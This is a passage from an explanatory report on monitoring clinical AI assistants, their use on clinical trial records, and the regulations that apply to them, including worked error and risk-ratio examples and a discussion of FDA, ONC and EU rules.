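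All this work takes staff and money. Keyes and colleagues list the cost for hospitals with limited resources among the main obstacles, and the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) warns that most health systems lack the people and money for comprehensive monitoring. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US regulator, the FDA, included a monitoring plan.

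### Why user feedback isn't enough

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are easy to add, but few people press them. About 5% of ChatEHR's users gave any feedback. At Saint-Luc, the volunteers in the pilot rated 47 of 815 answers, or 5.8%. After the hospital-wide launch, users left 190 ratings in five months, covering less than 1% of the answers. Clinicians are busy, and giving a reason takes extra clicks.

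Ratings also depend on users noticing errors. Suppose 1,000 of an assistant's 20,000 answers contain an error. If users notice a third of these and report 5% of those they notice, the hospital receives about 17 reports. If reports later fall to ten, the assistant may have improved, or users may have grown tired of reporting.

Users' ratings can mislead. One doctor at Saint-Luc gave an answer a thumbs-up but commented that it had failed to reproduce the details of an eye operation from a letter. The only hallucination users reported in the pilot was a statement that doctors were considering palliative care. No note mentioned this, but the doctor confirmed that it was true.

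*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) argues that complaints and sentinel events (serious, unexpected harm to a patient) are unlikely to be enough on their own. The Saint-Luc team reached the same conclusion from its own figures and suggests reviewing random samples of conversations, with a second model to look for unsafe answers. It also suggests logging indirect signs of trouble, such as how quickly a user asks another question.

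Shah and colleagues propose tracking how often users open the source documents, since people may verify less as they get used to the tool. This is one of the few measures that directly concern human review. A falling rate would be a warning, but a user can open a document without reading it, and a user who knows the patient may not need to open it.

### Deciding in advance when to pause

Keyes and colleagues recommend a written plan covering what to measure, when to review it, who must act and how. The example below is for a tool that drafts discharge summaries. The example's limits are invented, and each hospital would have to choose its own.

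| Event | Who acts | Action |
|---|---|---|
| A severe error reaches a signed document | Patient-safety lead, the same day | Suspend the tool in that department and investigate |
| 10 or more serious errors in a monthly sample of 200 drafts | Clinical lead | Suspend the tool everywhere and look for the cause |
| A type of document stops reaching the model | IT lead | Warn users on screen, or switch the tool off |
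| The vendor announces a new model | Data scientist | Rerun the test set before clinicians see the new version |

The second limit, ten serious errors in a monthly sample of 200 drafts, can be reached or missed by chance. If 2% of drafts normally contain a serious error, the sample will have about four, and it will reach ten in fewer than one month in a hundred, so false alarms should be rare. But if the true rate doubles to 4%, the sample will reach ten in only about 28% of months, and the hospital could easily go three months without noticing. At 6%, the chance is about 75% each month. A lower limit or a larger sample would detect a change sooner, but the first would cause more false alarms and the second would take more work. Dolin and colleagues argue for making such choices explicitly, with separate statistical tests for a change in the incoming data and for a fall in accuracy.

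Someone also needs the authority to act. Some organisations share responsibility for each model between a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional, according to IHI. Health Data Management advises hospitals to decide before launch who can override the tool immediately, who can suspend it across a unit, and who decides that it is safe to restart. Drills can test whether the plan works. The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) recommends naming a steward for each model and escalating from pausing the model to recalibrating it, then to retiring it.

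A hospital doesn't always need to suspend an assistant that makes errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists milder steps, such as redesigning the screen, retraining the model or limiting where staff may use it. If an assistant fails only on scanned letters, the hospital could exclude those letters and tell users. Whichever step it takes, clinicians must still be able to do the work without the tool, and a department that has relied on summaries for two years may find working without them slow.

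A hospital that rents its model can't rerun a test set before an update it doesn't know about. The contract should therefore require the vendor to give advance notice of every change and, if possible, to keep the old version available while the hospital tests the new one.

### Reporting incidents

A hospital that sees a rare fault once may take it for a fluke, but pooled reports can show that others have seen it too. ECRI (2026) announced on 25 August that its Problem Reporting Network, which has collected reports of faulty medical technology since 1972, now has a route for reporting AI errors. The service is free and confidential, and it accepts near misses as well as errors that reached a patient. ECRI's experts investigate each report and share their findings with the sender. By November, ECRI had begun to receive reports about AI and had an FDA contract to help develop a way of evaluating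 AI devices in everyday use.

ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or risk. In the past year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not and 35% weren't sure. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision. These are shares of respondents, so they don't show how often AI tools fail. The 35% who weren't sure may be the most important finding, since it is their job to know. An error rate can't be calculated from pooled reports either, because nobody counts the outputs that went unreported.

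Reporting has to be quick, or busy staff won't do it. TechNation quotes an ECRI engineer's advice on reporting faulty devices: the form should be easy to find, require few fields, prompt for the key facts and leave room for a description, and staff should have to report a problem only once. A form for a broken pump doesn't ask for everything an investigator needs to know about an AI error, though. A useful report on an assistant would include:

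- the exact output and what the record says instead, with the date of the source
- the user's request and the time
- the versions of the model and its standing instruction
- the documents the model received
- who noticed the error, at what point, and what happened to the patient.

The software can attach most of this automatically, so the clinician only has to mark the wrong sentence and add a line of explanation. Suppose a summary gives Mrs Adler's ejection fraction as 60%, and a pharmacist notices that her March ultrasound report gives 40% before anyone stops a heart drug. The clinician might write "EF wrong, see echo 12 March, pharmacist caught it, no harm." The attached list of documents shows whether the model received the March report. If it didn't, the developers need to fix the search. If it did, the model misread the report or used an older one, and the hospital should add the case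 to its test set to check the next version.

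## Using assistants on clinical trial records and data

A hospital that finds a wrong ejection fraction in a patient's summary can correct it before the next visit. In a clinical trial, the same wrong number becomes one of thousands of entries in a database. If enough entries are wrong in the same direction, the trial can exaggerate or hide a drug's effect, and doctors may then treat later patients based on a false result.

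### How a record becomes trial data

A trial follows a protocol, a written plan that sets out who may join, what staff must measure and which outcomes count. Suppose Ruth Adler joins a trial of a new heart-failure drug in July. Her information passes through seven steps:

1. Hospital staff compare her record with the protocol's eligibility criteria, and she gives her consent.
2. A computer assigns her at random to one arm of the trial, either the new drug or the comparison treatment.
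3. At each visit, a coordinator copies facts from her record into the trial's electronic forms. The original entries are the source data.
4. The sponsor, usually a drug company, checks the forms and sends the hospital a query about anything inconsistent.
5. Coders give each side effect (an "adverse event") a standard term, and staff grade its severity.
6. A committee of physicians decides whether an event, such as a hospital admission, meets the definition of an endpoint, an outcome on which the trial compares the two arms.
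7. The sponsor locks the database, reveals who received which treatment (unblinding) and runs the analysis.

Developers have tried language models at most of these steps. Mistakes in the first step can wrongly keep patients out of the trial or change which patients the results apply to. But they happen before the computer assigns a treatment, so they affect both arms alike and, unlike mistakes from the third step onwards, can't make a useless drug look effective.

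### Finding eligible patients

The best evidence is for screening patients for trials. At Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, Unlu and colleagues randomly assigned 4,476 patients to screening by staff alone or with RECTIFIER, a tool that searches patients' notes to assess whether the patients meet the criteria of a heart-failure trial. Staff then briefly checked the charts the tool had marked as eligible. Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds* reports that screening with the tool found 458 eligible patients and led to 35 enrolling, compared with 284 and 19 for staff alone. The people who phoned the patients didn't know which method had found them.

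The gain seems to have come from faster chart review. Blood (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Trials*, explains that staff spent equal hours on each group and found about 21% or 22% of patients eligible with either method. If those percentages are of the charts staff finished, they reviewed about 1,300 charts by hand and 2,200 with the tool. Running the model without retrieval would have cost about 150 times as much.

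Staff checked only the charts that RECTIFIER accepted, so the trial doesn't show how many eligible patients the tool rejected. In an earlier test, its accuracy on 13 criteria ranged from 97.9% to 100%, compared with 91.7% to 100% for staff, according to *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials*. Three of the researchers hold equity in a company called AIwithCare.

Cleveland Clinic did check some rejections when it used Synapsis AI, a system from Dyania Health, to look for participants in a trial for a rare heart disease. Cleveland Clinic's *AI Can Reliably Unlock EHR Data to Determine Clinical Trial Eligibility* reports that the system compared 1,476 records with 32 criteria in six days and proposed 46 patients. Investigators upheld 43 of these matches. Of the 30 patients they could approach immediately, routine screening over the previous 90 days had missed 29.

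The clinic also reports that 99% of the system's rejections were right, because physicians checked 200 of the more than 1,400 and found two mistakes. At that rate, the system would have missed about 14 suitable patients while finding 43, a sensitivity of roughly 75%. Because this estimate is based on only two mistakes, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 96%.

Dyania's system answered 96.2% of 7,700 questions about 100 patients correctly. It made an average of about three errors per patient, and only 12 patients had none. Cleveland Clinic's *AI-Driven Chart Review Accurately Identifies Potential Rare Disease Trial Participants* (2026) reports that seven patients enrolled in six days through the system, compared with ten in 90 days through routine screening. It also discloses that the clinic has invested in Dyania.

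Results in cancer are more mixed. Parikh, Kolla and Beothy ran a randomised comparison on the charts of 355 patients with lung or bowel cancer. Research staff were 76.5% accurate with a language model's help and 71.1% accurate without it, but took about 37 minutes per chart either way. Automation bias limited the benefit for some criteria. Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* reports that the model alone was less accurate than the staff, and that the AI company Mendel.ai funded the study.

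*AI-assisted workflow enables rapid, high-fidelity breast cancer clinical trial eligibility prescreening* (Rosenthal, Hahesy and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger time savings at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer centre. The system settled 61.9% of cases by itself and sent the rest to a person with its explanations filled in. Reviewers needed 43 seconds per case instead of 20 minutes. In 43 seconds, a reviewer is probably confirming the system's reasoning rather than searching the chart independently, so the reported accuracy depends heavily on whether the system found the right passages.

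*Evaluating the potential of ChatGPT for patient identification* describes a test that went badly. The test covered 124 cases discussed at breast cancer meetings, in which 19 patients qualified for a trial. ChatGPT-4.0 found every suitable patient for one trial and none for another.

| Screening test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reviewer workload | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six breast cancer trials, system and reviewers together | 98.4% | 98.7% | 38.1% of cases, 43 seconds each | Rosenthal and colleagues |
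| One rare heart disease trial | About 75%, estimated from a sample | Not reported | 46 of 1,476 charts | Cleveland Clinic |
| Breast cancer trials, ChatGPT-4.0 | 0–100%, depending on the trial | 83.2–95.7% | Not reported | *Evaluating the potential of ChatGPT for patient identification* |

When few people qualify for a trial, a tool can have high overall accuracy and still miss many eligible patients. A tool that rejected all 124 breast cancer patients would have been correct for 85% of them but missed everyone who was eligible. *Artificial intelligence in clinical trial participant recruitment and retention*, a meta-analysis of tools that pick out eligibility criteria, found a pooled accuracy of 93% but a sensitivity of only 80%. A trial site should therefore ask for a tool's sensitivity on the site's own protocol and have staff check a sample of rejected charts. Sites that keep records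 in languages other than English have a further reason to test, because researchers developed and tested the leading systems mostly on English-language records, as *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* points out.

### Extracting outcomes and side effects

Once a patient has joined a trial, staff have to find outcomes in the notes. Small pilots of using assistants for this look promising. In *AI-Assisted Clinical Data Abstraction From Electronic Health Records*, Microsoft Copilot extracted pain outcomes for patients who had received radiotherapy for osteoarthritis. Its results agreed closely with manual extraction, and the process took over 90% less time.

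Agreement on single values doesn't guarantee a sound result. In 2025, Flatiron Health, a US company that builds research databases from cancer records, proposed a fuller set of checks called VALID. It compares the model's error rate for each variable with that of trained people, searches for impossible or contradictory values, such as a treatment date after death, and repeats a known analysis with the extracted data to see whether the result changes. The last check can reveal many small errors that all push a survival estimate in the same direction.

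The most thorough study of side effects is *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Immune checkpoint inhibitors are cancer drugs that can make the immune system attack healthy organs. The study's system reads a note and looks for six such reactions. For each one it finds, it reports whether the reaction is current or past, how severe it is, and whether the clinician attributed it to the drug.

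The system had an F1 score of 0.92 for detecting current reactions in 263 older notes. F1 combines the share of real events found with the share of reported events that are real, and a perfect score is 1. For grading severity, the system scored 0.66. The team then ran it silently on 884 new notes over three months, and its overall score was 0.76. That score also covers severity, cause and certainty, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 0.92. The researchers attributed the drop to new note templates and a wider mix of patients. Severity labels matched the human review in only 62% of notes.

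In the last stage, 17 trial staff labelled 20 notes, some with the system's suggestions and some without, in random order.

| Result | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per note | 7.1 minutes | 4.0 minutes |
| All six current severity grades correct | 19.4% | 25.9% |
| Agreement between staff, first set of notes (1 is perfect) | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| Agreement between staff, second set | 0.51 | 0.82 |

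Staff agreed with one another far more often when they used the system, but about three-quarters of their completed notes still had at least one wrong grade. They had probably accepted the same wrong suggestions. Gallifant and colleagues raise this possibility, though their study couldn't distinguish useful consistency from uncritical acceptance of the suggestions. Trial teams often treat agreement between two reviewers as a sign of accuracy, but it no longer is one if both have seen the same model's answer.

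Coded rules still do some of this work better than language models. *LLM and CQL computable phenotypes for myocarditis adverse event feature and outcome* compares a model with coded rules for classifying possible myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. The rules were better for blood markers (F1 of 0.88, against 0.72 for the model), but a simple version of the rules found almost none of the symptoms, for which the model scored 0.90.

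### Querying inconsistent data

Suppose a form lists Mrs Adler's nausea as mild, but the description states that it put her in hospital. Someone has to send the site a query asking which is right. *Implementation of AI for Future Clinical Data Review* (Abbidi and Gali, 2026) cites an analysis that found 21,104 queries in an average trial. Staff wrote 7,560 of them by hand, at about €150 each, or about €1.1 million per trial.

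In *Leveraging AI to Accelerate Medical Data Cleaning*, Purri, Patel and Deurell (2025) tested a tool from their own company, Octozi. Ten experienced reviewers looked for planted errors in data for invented patients, first with a spreadsheet and then with the tool. Their error rate fell from 54.7% to 8.5%, and in half an hour they correctly handled about 20 entries instead of three.

The tool surely helped, but the size of the gain is doubtful. Everyone used the spreadsheet first, so they had practised before they used the tool, and only the tool came with a hands-on tutorial. The company also chose the six categories of planted errors.

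By itself, the software found 97.5% of the errors, and 77.2% of its flags were right. Errors made up 10% of the entries. If they made up only 2%, and the software still caught errors and wrongly flagged correct entries at the same rates, fewer than four in ten flags would be right, and the sites would have to answer many pointless queries.

### Judging endpoints

An endpoint committee may have to read hundreds of pages to decide whether a patient died of heart disease. Sivarajkumar, Ameri and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly split this task into two steps in *Automating Adjudication of Cardiovascular Events Using Large Language Models* (2025). The first step extracted events from the documents. In the second, GPT-4 worked through the possible causes of death using the committee's guidelines. Its answers matched the experts' in 68% of cases, which is far too few for it to replace them.

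Some of the loss came before GPT-4 judged anything, because the first step found only 71% of the relevant events. A second model then rated the written reasoning for 100 patients. It rated 98% of the explanations as logically consistent, but only 31% had the timeline right. A committee member who checked whether an explanation made sense, without opening the record, would therefore miss many errors. GPT-4 is old now, and newer models may do better, but the same test is worth repeating on them.

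A narrower task gave better results. In *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on transcripts of 1,046 calls from a Chinese heart trial. The model had to identify who was speaking and whether the patient had died, been admitted to hospital, had surgery or taken medicines. Sensitivity was 97.5% and specificity 95.0% across these questions, but 88.9% and 91.3% for hospital admissions alone. Without the extra training, the same model scored 51.4% and 10.6% on admissions.

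The model found all 22 deaths. One of its false reports of a death occurred because the speech-recognition software transcribed a similar-sounding Chinese word as "dead". The model also counted operations from before the trial as new events. The same error in Mrs Adler's case would count her June admission as an endpoint, although she joined in July.

Shi and colleagues call the task "preadjudication" because staff then look for hospital records to confirm what the patient reported. Limiting the task in this way is sensible and also protects the trial's result.

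### Checking tables and writing code

Before a sponsor submits a trial to regulators, programmers turn the locked data into hundreds of tables and figures, and the numbers have to match throughout. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (2026) describes a test of software for finding mismatches. The researchers simulated a lung cancer trial, produced its full set of tables and planted 15 errors in a copy. They use the clean set to measure false alarms and the copy to measure detection. In one variant of the software, a language model helps to interpret tables with unusual layouts, but it doesn't decide whether a number is correct. The software's rules already cover every type of error planted, so the test can't show how it would handle an unfamiliar type.

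A model can also treat random variation as meaningful. In *A Non-Destructive Methodological Framework for Modernizing Legacy Clinical Reporting Systems* (2026), a model reviewed a table of side effects and correctly identified that skin redness rose with the dose, from 8.1% on placebo to 61.9% on the high dose. It also flagged diarrhoea as an anomaly because the rate was higher on the low dose (11.9%) than on the high dose (10.7%), and offered three explanations. The percentages fit groups of 84 patients, so the difference would be ten patients against nine, which is too small to need an explanation.

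There is less evidence on analysis code. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* names hallucination and mapping errors as typical failures when models turn eligibility criteria into database queries. A mapping error, such as choosing the code for the wrong diagnosis, may produce a query that runs without an error message and returns a plausible number. Trials usually guard against such errors by having a second programmer write the analysis independently and compare the results. This works less well if both programmers use the same model.

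### How errors change a trial's result

Suppose a trial has 5,000 patients in each arm. In truth, 10% of the comparison arm and 8% of those on the new drug have a heart attack. The risk ratio is 8/10, or 0.80, so the drug prevents a fifth of heart attacks. An assistant finds the events in patients' notes with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. The recorded rate in each arm combines the real events it finds with its false alarms:

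- comparison arm: 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 10.8%
- new drug: 0.90 × 0.08 + 0.02 × 0.92 = 9.0%

| Assistant's performance | Events recorded, comparison arm | Events recorded, new drug | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 500 | 400 | 0.80 |
| Sensitivity 90%, specificity 98% in both arms | 540 | 452 | 0.84 |
| The same, but sensitivity 80% for the new drug | 540 | 412 | 0.76 |
| Sensitivity 90%, specificity 100% in both arms | 450 | 360 | 0.80 |

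In the second row, the assistant adds about 90 false heart attacks to each arm. These are unrelated to the drug, so they make its benefit look smaller. The sponsor would need about 4,500 patients per arm, instead of 3,200, to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With the sensitivity and specificity that Shi and colleagues found for hospital admissions, the ratio would be 0.90, and the trial would show only half of the drug's benefit.

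Dilution can understate a drug's side effects as well as its benefits, so it isn't a safe error. If a drug raised the rate of a serious reaction from 8% to 10%, the same errors would shrink the ratio from 1.25 to 1.19 and make the drug look safer.

In the third row, the assistant misses more events among patients on the new drug, so the drug looks better than it is. Even a drug with no effect would seem to prevent 9% of heart attacks, because the assistant would record 490 events instead of 540. A larger trial wouldn't correct this, because it would only make the biased estimate more precise.

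A model's sensitivity could differ between arms for several reasons. Notes may name the drug, and the model may have learned from published papers that the drug protects the heart. Side effects may also send patients on one treatment to hospital more often, making their records longer. Shi and colleagues found a possible sign of such a difference: their model's agreement with the experts about medicine use was associated with treatment group (odds ratio 2.8). However, overall accuracy was almost identical in the two groups (93.4% and 93.9%), and the team tested many factors, so the association may be due to chance.

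### Keeping the errors equal and finding them

The safeguard in the fourth row of the table appears to require the least work. If physicians check every event the assistant reports and remove the false ones, the ratio returns to 0.80, even though the assistant still misses a tenth of the events. In this example, they would read about 1,000 charts instead of 10,000. This corrects the ratio only if the assistant misses the same share of events in both arms.

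Hiding the treatment from the assistant makes its error rates more likely to be similar in each arm of the trial. The software should remove the treatment assignment, the drug's name and any test result that reveals the treatment before the model reads the notes. As a simple check, a person or another model can guess the arm from the edited text. If the guesses are much better than chance, the text still contains clues. Blinding can't correct for records that are longer or more detailed in one arm.

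In **double extraction**, a person extracts the same data as the assistant without seeing its answer. The results of Gallifant and colleagues show why the person mustn't see it. The sample of patients checked this way should come from both arms and include some for whom the assistant reported nothing, because their records include events it missed. Someone outside the blinded trial team can then compare the assistant's errors between arms.

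A random sample may be too small to show a difference in missed events between the arms. In the third row, the assistant missed 50 events among 4,460 unflagged patients in the comparison arm and 80 among 4,588 on the new drug. If reviewers read 500 of these charts from each arm, they would expect to find about six missed events in the comparison arm and nine in the new-drug arm, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They will learn more by concentrating on unflagged patients with some other sign of a heart attack, such as an emergency visit or a raised heart-muscle marker in the blood. The plan should set out this choice in advance, and reviewers should apply it equally to both arms.

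The sponsor also has to fix the model version, its instructions and its settings before anyone sees results by treatment. Otherwise the team could try several versions and keep the one that gives a result of 0.76 instead of 0.84, perhaps believing that it reads the notes better. Changing any of these partway through is less harmful if it affects both arms equally, but it makes the error rate harder to estimate. The simplest solution is to process every patient's documents with one version at the end.

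Keeping a rented model unchanged is difficult because the supplier may withdraw it. A sponsor can use an open-weight model and keep a copy, or store every output with its input text. Storing outputs is useful even when the sponsor has a copy of the model, because a model can give a different answer when asked again, as Mount Sinai found with its summaries.

### What trial rules ask

The international standard for running clinical trials is the good clinical practice guideline, ICH E6(R3). Regulators and industry agreed the current version in January 2025. It has applied in the European Union since July 2025, and the US FDA published it in September 2025. The guideline requires source records to be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original, accurate and complete. Anyone who changes an entry must leave the original visible, and an audit trail must record who changed what and when. Sponsors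 must also validate computer systems in proportion to each system's risk and protect blinding when they handle data.

The guideline doesn't set special rules for language models, but how it applies to them is fairly clear. An assistant's summary can't replace the source record. If an assistant enters "heart attack, 3 September" on a form, an inspector should be able to find the passage it relied on, the model version and instructions, and the name of the person who accepted or changed the entry.

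The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI in decisions about drugs recommends that sponsors assess whether a model is credible for one stated use. The sponsor defines the question and the model's role, assesses the risk, plans and carries out tests, documents the results, and decides whether the model is good enough. Risk depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. A tool that flags possible heart attacks for a committee to confirm therefore needs less proof than one that decides alone. The draft excludes uses that only save effort and don't affect patients' safety or the reliability of results. Before relying on the draft's wording, a sponsor should check whether a final version has replaced it.

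In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published ten joint principles for AI in drug development. The agencies call for a clearly defined use, testing in proportion to risk, documented data and monitoring over the model's life. The principles are too general to show whether a sensitivity of 90% is enough, so the sponsor has to justify that figure for its own trial, ideally with a calculation like the one above.

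The EMA's reflection paper of September 2024 is stricter about timing. For the late-stage trials that support a drug's approval, sponsors must lock the model and the steps that prepare its data, and document both in the statistical analysis plan, before they open the data used to test the drug's effect. If the sponsor of Mrs Adler's trial changed the assistant's instructions after opening that data, the EMA would treat the new analysis as post hoc, and the sponsor couldn't use it as confirmatory evidence that the drug works.

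## Which regulations apply

Outside clinical trials, the rules for an assistant depend mainly on whether the law counts it as a medical device. The maker of a device must show that it is safe and works as intended, and for riskier devices a regulator or an approved body examines the evidence before the product goes on sale. If the assistant isn't a device, most of that work falls to the hospital. Privacy law applies in both cases.

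The US FDA judges each function of a product separately, so a record system's summaries can be exempt from medical device rules even though a sepsis alarm on the same screen is regulated as a device. Regulators also consider the maker's intentions, which they infer from advertising as well as disclaimers. A "for information only" footer may do little to protect a vendor that promotes its summaries as a way to catch missed diagnoses.

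### When US law exempts decision support

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions from device law. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on the exemption, lists the four criteria in the statute. A function must meet all of them:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
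2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional isn't meant to rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

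An assistant that reads only text usually meets the first two criteria. A radiologist's report is medical information, but the scan is a medical image, and software that interprets it is a device. A single potassium result is also medical information, but the FDA regards a series of hourly heart rates as a pattern. The exemption covers only tools for professionals, so a vendor that offers the same advice to patients or their families loses it.

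The hardest criterion to judge is independent review. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling give clinicians:

- the intended purpose, users and patients
- the input data the software needs, and the quality it requires
- a plain description of how the developer built and tested the algorithm, including the data and study results
- relevant facts about the patient, with a warning about missing or unexpected data.

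These recommendations aren't binding, and vendors may use other methods if clinicians can still review the basis for the software's output. An exempt product doesn't go through FDA review before launch, so the vendor is the first to decide whether it qualifies for the exemption.

Two of the recommendations are hard for record-reading assistants to meet. Many vendors rent a general-purpose model whose developer publishes little about its training data, so they can't tell a hospital whether that data resembles its patients. A retrieval-based assistant also can't warn about a document its search never found. If it misses the 2009 letter about Ruth Adler's collapse after a penicillin injection, every source it shows will support the answer "sulfa antibiotic", and her doctor could review them all without learning that the letter is missing.

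### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a small correction on 29 January. The main change concerns software that gives a single answer. Under the 2022 guidance, a tool that gave one specific diagnosis or treatment, or a risk score for a particular disease, was a device, while a tool that gave a list of options could be exempt.

The FDA still considers a specific output or directive to fail the third criterion. But it no longer intends to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the function meets the other criteria. Its examples include software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, and software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events. The FDA would still regulate the cardiovascular software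 if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

The FDA calls this enforcement discretion. The software is still legally a device, so the agency could resume enforcement without any action by Congress. The guidance gives examples but no general test for when only one option is appropriate. A model may present a wrong diagnosis as the only reasonable one.

Lawyers disagree about how much the FDA's updates change. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls them incremental. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider them more than minor and find it unusual that the FDA didn't ask for public comment first.

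### Three outputs from one record

A plain summary of Mrs Adler's past year is the easiest case to classify. The FDA lists patient data reports and summaries among its examples of exempt functions, provided that clinicians can review the basis for them. Links to the original notes would help meet that condition.

Adding "Consider a lower dose" to the summary "Creatinine has risen since the furosemide dose doubled" can change the software's regulatory position. The output would then recommend a single treatment, so the vendor would have to rely on the FDA's enforcement discretion. The FDA takes the same approach to software that summarises a radiologist's written findings and adds a specific diagnostic recommendation.

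Suppose Mrs Adler has been tired for three months, and the assistant ranks the possible causes as worsening heart failure, anaemia and an underactive thyroid. A ranked list can be exempt, but only if her doctor can see the basis for the ranking. The software in one of the FDA's examples fails this test. It suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, and its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The task isn't urgent, but the software is still a device because the vendor hasn't adequately disclosed the input data, shown that the development and test data were independent, or identified the variables that most influenced the recommendations.

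A language model's ranking could fail for the same reasons. Asking the model to explain itself may not be enough, because it can write a plausible explanation that doesn't reflect how it produced the ranking.

The FDA classes software that warns of urgent deterioration as a medical device. One of its examples is software that detects sepsis or stroke from a patient's medical information and sounds an alarm, which counts as a device because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for the alarm. Another is software that predicts hospital admission from a heart-failure patient's daily heart rate, oxygen level and blood pressure. A vendor offering such warnings for Mrs Adler would need to follow device law, even if the rest of its assistant was exempt.

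### Federal transparency duties and their removal

Other US rules apply to record systems. ONC, the federal health information technology office, certifies these systems, and hospitals use certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Certified systems support care at more than 96% of hospitals, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*.

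ONC finalised its HTI-1 rule in December 2023. Since January 2025, the rule has required developers of predictive tools to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that these cover who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, known risks, training data and performance, and how the developer will maintain and monitor it. Developers must also manage the tool's risks.

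The definition of a predictive tool is broad enough to include language models that support decisions, but it is less clear whether it covers those that only summarize. The duties apply only to tools that developers supply as part of certified software, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) describes, so they wouldn't cover an assistant that a hospital built itself, such as Stanford's ChatEHR.

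These duties are about to end. ONC's final HTI-5 rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), removes both the source attributes and the risk-management duty. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, apart from a few provisions that start on 1 January, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria. It removed 14 and revised seven, according to Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026), but it made the full cut to AI transparency requirements that it had proposed.

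ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the information during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also considered algorithm safety a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some pointed out that the information's main readers were hospitals' purchasing and safety teams.

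The commenters have the stronger argument. ONC leaves safety to the FDA, but the FDA exempts many of these tools. The remaining rule, on nondiscrimination, requires hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. It doesn't require anyone to measure how often a summary is wrong.

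A hospital can still obtain the information through its contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals require the 31 attributes in the purchase agreement and again with every model update. A vendor that claims the FDA exemption should already have much of this information, because the FDA recommends giving clinicians similar facts about data and testing. If the vendor can't supply it, the hospital has reason to doubt the claim.

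### The Joint Commission's guidance and certification

The Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of US hospitals, published guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies. The guidance covers governance, privacy, data security, bias and the reporting of safety events. It is not binding (Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*). Hospitals can build local validation and monitoring into their existing processes, according to HIT Consultant (2025).

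In 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary AI certification for healthcare organizations, which doesn't certify individual products. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that the standards include governance, data management, reducing risk and bias, and monitoring safety. CHAI has published matching playbooks on topics such as risk assessments and vendor oversight, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey health system, announced in July that it was the first to earn the certification.

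The certificate shows a buyer that a hospital has a process for checking its AI tools, but it isn't evidence about any one assistant's error rate or how many errors the hospital's clinicians catch.

### The European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease. The regulation has no exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can review, so a tool that is exempt in the United States can still be a device in Europe.

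EU guidance on medical software does not treat programs as medical devices if they only store, transmit or display information, or perform a simple search. An assistant that finds Mrs Adler's latest ultrasound report is close to that description. But the European Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that software is a medical device if it checks a patient's data against the drugs a doctor plans to prescribe and detects contraindications and excessive doses, even though it doesn't act on the body.

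Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least a class IIa device. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. For all three classes, an independent organisation called a notified body has to assess the maker's compliance.

That assessment also connects device law to the EU's AI Act. An AI system that is a medical device is high-risk under the Act if it needs assessment by a notified body. The Act then adds duties that bear directly on human review:

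- **Human oversight:** the maker must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and ignore or override its output. The hospital must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.
- **Logging:** the system must record events automatically, and the hospital must keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
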